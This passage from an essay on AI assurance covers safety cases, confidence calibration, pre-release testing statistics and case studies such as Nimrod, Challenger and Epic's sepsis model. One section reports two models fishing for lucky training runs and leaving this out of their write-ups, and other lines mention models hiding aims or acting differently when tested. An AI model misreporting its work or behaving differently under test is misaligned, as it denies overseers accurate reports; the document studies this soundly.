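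Proponents of this view argue that a model's ability varies sharply between similar tasks. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one beyond its abilities. Permission to use a model should therefore cover a particular use, and a general explanation of the model doesn't show whether nurses can rely on it for discharge notes.

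Another reason is that societies already license experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A surgeon can get a licence without explaining how her brain works. She passes examinations and works under supervision, patients can sue her, and a regulator can stop her from practising.

Konrad and colleagues also cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect a hazard from a model's internal signals and how well the model's output dealt with it. Similarly, a researcher might detect a patient's recent fall in the notes tool's internal signals even though the summary omits it. This is one study in one setting, but one clear case is enough to show that a model with good internal information can still give a poor answer.

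They would instead require six things of any deployment in a high-stakes field:

- a defined area of use
- outputs that someone independent can check
- monitoring after release
- a named organisation that is accountable
- a way for affected people to challenge a decision
- a procedure for withdrawing the system

Each safeguard scores one or zero, and the lowest score is the overall result. If the notes tool had the first five safeguards but nobody had authority to withdraw it, its result would be zero, however accurate its summaries were. This rule prevents an owner from hiding a missing safeguard behind a good average, but somebody still has to judge whether each safeguard is adequate.

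The comparison with surgeons has limits. Medical boards have long experience of how surgeons go wrong, and a supplier can replace an AI model overnight. Outside checks may also be weak at detecting a model that behaves well in tests while pursuing some other aim. Konrad and colleagues concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect this, and that it is necessary where no other signal is reliable. An owner might therefore need evidence from inside such a model before deploying it, but that is a much narrower requirement than a full explanation of every tool that summarises notes.

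### The Nimrod inquiry

People who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and neglect evidence that it isn't. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, consider this confirmation bias a credible criticism of the method. The best-known example is the safety case for a British military aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, the aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked or overflowed onto a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, but the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the aircraft only the year before the accident. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to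 a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the report's executive summary, which says the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many remained. The Ministry of Defence's team later classified the fatal hazard as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

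The Nimrod safety case gave people a reason to stop looking for existing flaws. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed a dozen faults common in military safety cases. Two were that authors argued that equipment was safe when they should have examined why it might not be, and that auditors checked the process but ignored the substance. He added that witnesses at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made similar complaints, so the problem was neither new nor confined to one aircraft.

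Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended shorter documents, written in-house with the help of those who operate and maintain the equipment, and wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

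### Independent reviewers and recorded doubts

Defenders of assurance cases respond to the charge of bias by proposing that someone independent try to refute the case and that the document record any remaining doubts.

The Nimrod had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, whose representatives signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Srivastava distinguishes four levels of independence: the team that built the system, a separate team under the same managers, a department with its own reporting line, and an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. QinetiQ's failure was separate from its level of independence, because even the most independent reviewer has to read the evidence and be willing to withhold a signature. The hospital could ask its reviewer to spend a week searching for patients whose summaries would mislead a nurse, and to report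 what the search covered, since that report would be hard to write without reading anything.

Writing doubts down makes it harder to treat an unanswered question as a favourable answer. R-BED labels a claim "unresolved" if a question about it remains open and "refuted" if it has been disproved. Konrad and colleagues want evaluators to report their disagreements and preserve minority opinions under the dissenters' names. Under rules like these, a summary of the Nimrod safety case would have shown that 40% of the hazards were open, and nobody could have signed the case off as complete. But BAE Systems concealed that figure, so a reviewer also needs access to the original list of hazards and can't rely on the owner's summary.

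Both safeguards are sensible responses to what went wrong with the Nimrod, but there is little evidence yet of how much they help with AI. One of Srivastava's untested hypotheses is that independent reviewers find failures that a system's builders miss.

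## Is confidence ever evidence?

The people who signed the Nimrod's safety case were already sure that the aircraft was safe, and it still had an accident. But confidence can be evidence when there is a record of accurate judgments behind it. If it has rained on about 80% of the days for which a forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain, her next forecast of 80% is a good reason to take an umbrella. AI models, their users and the companies that run them also have records, and researchers have measured some of them.

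### Calibration and discrimination

To check a model's calibration, a tester sorts its answers into bands by stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over all bands of (the band's share of all answers) × (the gap between accuracy and average stated confidence in the band)

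Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 600 of them with 95% confidence and 400 with 60%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 480 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 400 | 220 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11, so the stated confidence is wrong by 11 percentage points on average. For answers given with 95% confidence, it is wrong by 15 points, and people are least likely to check those answers.

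A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not mean that a model's confidence scores can help find its wrong answers. If a model gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right, its ECE is zero, but a caseworker with time to check 100 answers would do no better using the scores than choosing at random.

Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it with the AUC, which here is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. The model that always gives 70% has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the model in the table has an AUC of 0.64.

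### Models' estimates of their own success

In August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a model from OpenAI, compiled a list of 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. It included only those it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and then tried to settle them. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's estimates with the results for 87 of the problems, after removing 13 that were already solved or had faulty wording.

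| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's estimated chance of success averaged 62%, but it solved 10% of the problems, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.51. Solving nine open problems is remarkable, so even a very capable model can estimate its own capability badly.

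The estimates were still somewhat useful. Their AUC was 0.71, and four of the 17 problems rated at 75% or more were solved (24%), compared with 7% of the rest. A mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with those 17. The AUC is rough because it depends on only nine successes, at least five of which came from two groups of closely related problems. The model's overconfidence may also be exaggerated because it chose the list itself. It was more likely to include a problem if it had underestimated the difficulty, so its overconfidence might be smaller on a list that someone else had chosen.

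Coding agents have done worse at ranking. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks each. For every finished piece of code, they asked another agent running on the same model to estimate the chance that the code worked. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but 35% of the code worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.58, so the estimates barely separated code that worked from code that didn't.

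The average is easy to correct. Once researchers know the results, they can fit a curve that turns each stated estimate into a more realistic one. This cut the ECE for GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction keeps the estimates in the same order, so it can't improve the AUC, and most of the corrected estimates must lie close to 35%. A manager could use them to predict how much of the next batch will fail, but they would hardly help the manager decide which pieces to check.

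Kaddour and colleagues had more success when they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs. One task was to make a library catalogue return a new kind of book identifier. An agent that simply reviewed the code gave it an 85% chance of working. An agent told to find bugs noticed that another part of the program would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the code a 25% chance. The code failed, so the second agent's prediction was better. The bug it found was even more useful, because a programmer could confirm it without trusting the agent.

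Asking a different company's model for a second opinion may not help much. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before any work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. All three usually predicted success on tasks they went on to fail.

### Better results on some tasks

Other tests are more favourable to the models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some had answers that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026, so a model had to attach low confidence to its guesses to score well.

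The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser.

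The Brier score also rewards correct answers, but accuracy explains only part of the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, so the variation in its confidence did carry information. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 with a constant 70.5%, so the variation in the volunteer's confidence carried more information than the model's. One volunteer is too few to show how models compare with people in general, but the result does show that a model's stated confidence can carry information.

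It is harder to know when a good result will carry over to other work. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that when GPT-5.2 gave its highest level of confidence on proof tasks, that confidence was within one percentage point of its actual accuracy. But GPT-5.2-Codex, a version for programming, is the model that predicted 73% of its code would work when 35% did.

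Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested several models on reading values from images of charts and tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of only 89%. A buyer who went by stated confidence would have rated Gemini 3.1 Pro level with GPT-5.6 Sol and above Fable 5, although it was the least accurate of the three.

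Sánchez, who works for the AI company Toryx, also tested six models as financial analysts who had to find facts in a folder of documents. Adding irrelevant documents to the folder made every model less accurate, by between 4 and 18 percentage points. Sánchez found that stated confidence did not reliably reveal the wrong answers, and recommends that models supply a "receipt" for each claim, a link to the document that supports it. An audit of the grading program showed that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the program marked answers. The case for receipts does not depend on the grading, because someone who has to sign a credit report can open the linked document and read it, but has no comparable way to check a stated confidence of 98%.

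Researchers can also estimate confidence from an agent's behaviour, without relying on the agent's own assessment. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), by Salesforce's AI research group, describes a simple statistical model that predicts whether an agent's run succeeded from measurements taken throughout the run. The model beat strong existing methods on both calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks.

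### Grading that rewards guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) attributes much of models' hallucination to the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests teach them to guess. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

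They propose to state a confidence target in each question and deduct points for wrong answers. If the target is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so a target of 90% means a deduction of nine points. The average score for answering is then:

- With an 80% chance of being right: 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point
- With a 95% chance of being right: 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points

Answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds the target, so guessing below the target loses points on average. Kalai and colleagues call this scoring rule a socio-technical remedy because it works only if the people who run influential leaderboards adopt it.

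Some evidence fits this account. Models first learn to predict text, and this stage tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities, since a poorly calibrated model would make worse predictions. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for preferred answers. But the theory explains confident guesses better than it explains inflated percentages, because a test that grades only the answer would not penalise a model for adding that it was 20% sure.

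A model's report on its own work can mislead in a way that better calibration would not fix. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a method of training AI models. Epoch AI compared the models' methods with a recent one by human researchers, which neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

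Both models reported better results than these. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5's working notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also presented existing ideas as new.

Owen and Bye do not say whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either way, the information a reader needed was in the notes but not in the write-ups, so the researchers had to check every result. This was one research task with two models, but it is a good reason to keep an agent's logs and read them before accepting its summary.

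### How wording and length affect users

Chatbot users seldom see a percentage showing how likely an answer is to be correct, and they judge it mostly by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* with 301 participants in the United States. Each participant read a language model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

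The researchers also recorded the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. These figures, which users don't normally see, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only about 0.6 for participants who read the models' ordinary explanations. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely mistakes, and most of it was missing from the text people read.

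In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants trusted answers that began "I am sure" more than answers that began "I am not sure", as one would hope. But they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and there was no good evidence that this difference was real.

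This is a problem for any organisation that measures its users' trust. If the benefits office made its chatbot's replies three times as long, claimants might well trust them more, and a satisfaction survey would show an improvement, even though the chatbot would give just as many wrong deadlines.

Users' trust became better calibrated, and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, when the model's wording matched its internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared only on doubtful answers. The researchers estimated this effect by selecting the cases in which wording and confidence happened to match. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same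 questions. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask a colleague.

The models in this study, which included GPT-3.5, are now old, and the participants had little at stake. A nurse who reads summaries every day might respond differently. But the effect of length depends on how people read, which has probably changed less than the models have. How people behave when their job is to supervise an AI system is a separate matter.

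### Challenger and the estimates of failure

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the shuttle's solid-fuel rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman asked how likely people at NASA, the US space agency, had thought such a loss was.

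Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

A range safety officer had examined nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

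The managers also relied on the shuttle's earlier successes. All 24 flights before Challenger's last had succeeded. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79%, so the successful flights hardly counted against the engineers' estimate. There had also been warning signs on some of those flights. Engineers had found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. Because an experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut through a whole radius, officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

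Engineers disagreed about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail. Those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's management again said 1 in 100,000. The most optimistic estimates came from the company that made the engines and the managers who needed support for the programme. Feynman suggested that managers might have exaggerated to secure government funding, or might sincerely have believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

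Feynman put the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight at around 1 in 100. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' lack of confidence was therefore good evidence, and a manager would have been wrong to dismiss it as opinion.

Feynman praised one part of the shuttle programme, its flight software. A separate group tested each release as a critical customer would and treated any error it found as very serious. It had found only about six. Some managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the programme. Cutting them would have removed the evidence that justified the managers' confidence.

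### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also be wrong about a tool they use every day. In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own work, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to METR's follow-up (2026). The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

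The developers had no obvious reason to overrate the tools, so removing incentives is not always enough to make people's judgements accurate. They lacked a comparison, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it. The trial supplied that comparison by averaging over many tasks.

The result applied to AI tools of early 2025, and METR started a larger trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before, and 4% less for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR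 had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

The follow-up makes the slowdown a poor guide to current tools, but developers were still wrong to think that AI was helping them at the time. Many think it helps now, when it probably does, so a company that had relied on their impressions would not have noticed the change. Their enthusiasm also made the benefit harder to measure, because METR could not time the work that developers refused to do without AI.

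### Justified confidence

Defenders of confidence can fairly reply that the people and models in all these cases were confident without adequate grounds. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's final report, recommends that agencies develop and use AI only with "justified confidence". The term comes from an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, which defines assurance as the grounds for such confidence and calls for stronger grounds when people depend more heavily on a system.

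The commission recognised that a commander must eventually decide without certainty, and has to ask "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" It also thought that existing testing methods could not provide adequate grounds for confidence in AI. It called for a new kind of TEVV, with continuous testing, and for NIST to provide standards and metrics.

Justified confidence is a conclusion from evidence, but it can still inform someone who hasn't seen that evidence. A nurse with no time to read the statistician's report on the hospital's ranking tool may reasonably rely on the statistician's judgement, particularly if earlier judgements have proved correct. The medical director, who has read the report, should not count the statistician's confidence as an additional reason to approve the tool. That confidence comes from the same 2,000 records as the report, so counting it separately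 would use those records twice.

Confidence can count as evidence to the extent that similar claims from the same source have proved correct, so the slogan that confidence is not evidence is too broad. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates deserved some weight as a ranking of problems but almost none as probabilities. The shuttle engineers' estimate deserved more weight than the managers' because it agreed with the history of similar rockets.

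The record also has to come from the same kind of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's good score on multiple-choice questions would have misled anyone who used it to judge the model's reading of charts. For an AI system, the model version and instructions must also match, since Kaddour and colleagues changed an agent's estimates considerably just by asking it to look for bugs.

Finally, nobody should gain by sounding sure. Otherwise a model's developers, or a manager who wants a product approved, have a reason to raise the confidence figure after the record was made. When speakers would gain by sounding sure, their doubt is often more informative than their confidence, but this is not a reliable rule for models. Kaddour and colleagues found that two of their three coding models usually became less confident as a task went on, but by about the same amount whether they were going to succeed or fail.

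### A test for one system

Suppose the bank's refund agent attaches a confidence level to each decision. The bank wants to act on decisions at 90% or more without review and send the others to employees. (The figures are invented.) It first collects 2,000 ordinary claims and records the agent's decision and confidence for each. Employees then decide the same claims without seeing the agent's decisions, and a senior colleague settles any differences.

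| Agent's stated confidence | Claims | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 1,500 | 30 (2%) |
| Below 90% | 500 | 100 (20%) |

The confidence figure is informative here. If employees checked only the claims with confidence below 90%, they would review a quarter of the total and catch 100 of the 130 errors. A random quarter would include about 33 errors. If the error rate had been the same in both rows of the table, the bank would have learned to ignore the confidence figure.

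A confidence figure may be informative and still let through too many errors. At 50,000 claims a day, 37,500 would go through without review, and at a 2% error rate, 750 of those would be decided wrongly. Whether the bank can accept that depends on its risk tolerance and on who is harmed by the errors.

The bank should also find out whether the agent can recognise its own mistakes or only difficult claims. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a single score across all tasks mixes real foresight with differences in difficulty. For example, the agent may be confident about duplicate charges, which are easy, and unsure about faulty goods, which are hard. If its confidence does not separate right from wrong decisions within either group, the bank could ignore it and send every claim about faulty goods to an employee.

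The same method works for people. Before the trial, the bank could ask the manager responsible for the agent, and someone from another department, to write down how many errors they expect in 2,000 claims. After several such trials it would know how much weight to give each person's estimate.

The agent's record no longer applies when the supplier changes the model, so the bank would have to repeat the trial. The bank should also check whether it pays the supplier a fee for every claim that no employee reviews, because that would give the supplier a reason to make the next version state 90% more often. The bank can guard against this by continuing to send employees a random sample of the claims above 90%, without telling them which claims those are.

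## Does testing before release predict performance in use?

The bank ran its trial on 2,000 ordinary claims, so the results are a reasonable guide to next week's claims. Developers usually have to test a model before they know who will use it, on questions written for the test. People who work on AI risk disagree about how much weight to give a good result on such a test.

Many developers treat strong test results as the main ground for release, and Feakins and colleagues criticised AI safety cases for this. The approach has considerable merit, because tests can find a fault before it harms anyone and other people can repeat them. Without tests, the decision to release would depend on someone's impression of the system, and such impressions have often been wrong.

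Critics, including Schwartz and colleagues and many safety engineers, consider a good test score weak evidence of how a system will perform in a different setting. Both sides would hold back a system that failed badly, so they disagree mainly about how much weight to give a pass.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of the cases it meets. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

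(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

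The hospital's two doctors read 300 summaries and found no serious mistakes, which is just enough to support the claim in its safety case that fewer than 1 in 100 summaries contain one. The true rate might be far lower, but the hospital can't tell that from 300 summaries. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the doctors would have to compare 30,000 summaries with the full notes and find no serious mistakes. At 15 minutes each, that would take 7,500 hours, or about four years' work for one doctor. If they found a single serious mistake, they would need about 47,000 summaries.

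*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered more than 270 million miles, but in service rather than in testing before release.

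Under the rule, common, minor failures take fewer tests to detect. A benefits office can learn in an afternoon whether its chatbot gets opening hours wrong 1 time in 100. Rare, serious failures need the most tests, and they usually matter most to the decision to release.

### Why the rule is optimistic for AI

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and representative, that the testers notice every failure, and that the system stays the same. Each assumption can fail for AI.

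The hospital might try to reach 30,000 tests by having software reword the notes of 300 patients 100 times each. But if the model summarises a patient's notes correctly in one wording, it will probably do so in most of the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions per patient and ρ measures how closely results for the same patient agree, from 0 to 1. With 100 versions and a ρ of 0.5, the 30,000 tests provide about as much evidence as 594 independent ones. The upper bound is then about 1 in 200.

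Tests reveal nothing about the kinds of cases they leave out. Suppose 2% of the hospital's patients arrive from another hospital with notes in an unfamiliar format, and the tool makes a serious mistake with a quarter of them. Those mistakes alone would affect 1 in 200 of all patients, and a million error-free tests on the other 98% would not reveal them.

Testers also have to recognise failures. If the two doctors notice only two-thirds of serious mistakes, their 300 summaries provide as much evidence as 200 checked without missing any, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 1.5%. This problem gets worse as models improve, because their mistakes become harder to spot.

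When a supplier updates a model, the version in use is no longer the version that was tested. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing describes evaluation results as "time-bound" and says this limitation is especially serious for AI. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they do in use.

Testers can fix much of this by drawing cases at random from real use, having a second doctor look for missed mistakes, and repeating the tests after each update. But for some properties, no amount of better testing is enough. NIST writes that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models, and that evaluators will often have to rely on probabilities instead.

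### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that alerts hospital staff to patients who are likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without.

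In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan checked the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* gives the AUC as 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

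Epic and the researchers could both have been right about their own data, because they defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as accepting Epic's analysis but not its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. These codes record what a hospital charged for and are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. The researchers used a clinical definition instead. In testing terms, the model had passed verification against Epic's definition but failed validation against the clinical definition, which was the one doctors cared about.

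Another likely cause was that the model used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already. A model can score well on old records by relying on these orders, but on a ward it warns doctors about infections they already suspect.

Michigan's result did not hold everywhere either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. One hospital's test was therefore a poor guide to another hospital's results, whoever ran it. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, attributes such variation in sepsis models' performance to differences in patients, medical practice and data quality.

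Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. This version used a different kind of model, addressed criticisms of the first version's method and let each hospital adjust the model to local records. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) then followed the new version through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. To compare the four systems, they set the alarm threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

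| Health system | AUC | Alarm threshold (0–100) | Patients with sepsis | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

This time the developer's tests predicted the AUC well, and if anything slightly underestimated it. The new version also outperformed the first at every site. The first version's AUC had ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across those sites. These results are evidence against concluding from the 2021 study that a developer's tests are worthless.

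But a hospital could not predict from the AUC how many false alarms to expect. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. Among 1,000 patients at MetroHealth, about 18 have sepsis, and the model flags 11 of them. It also wrongly flags 39 of the other 982, or 4%. The hospitals' thresholds also differed. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have had fewer false alarms but caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

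The AUCs in the table also count each patient once. In use, the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff must decide about each alarm as it comes. When Wong and colleagues judged individual scores by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUCs fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. Staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alarms to find one such case, although silencing repeat alarms for some hours would reduce their workload. The analysis also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, mostly because patients met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available.

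Correct warnings typically came before doctors had ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests, with a median lead of 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the site. The study was not designed to determine whether patients did better as a result.

Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally, which it can do with a silent trial, where the model scores current patients but nobody sees the scores. With 100 sepsis cases, a hospital could estimate the share the model catches to within about ten percentage points. Michigan had about 11 cases a day in the study, so it would collect 100 in nine days, and MetroHealth would need three weeks. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of the model, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

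### The Oxford trial with members of the public

A silent trial uses real patients but leaves out the people who act on the scores. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what difference such people make.

Doctors wrote ten short medical scenarios, each with an agreed answer about what care the patient should seek, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom what they would do in such a situation and which conditions might explain the symptoms. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use any other method, such as a web search. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

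| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

Participants with a model chose the right kind of care no more often than the control group, and were less likely to name a relevant condition. A hospital that had seen only the 94.9% result would have expected them to do better on both.

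The conversations show where information was lost. Participants often left out important symptoms, much as the benefits claimant left out her partner's job. Models often named a relevant condition alongside others, and participants did not always pick it out. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

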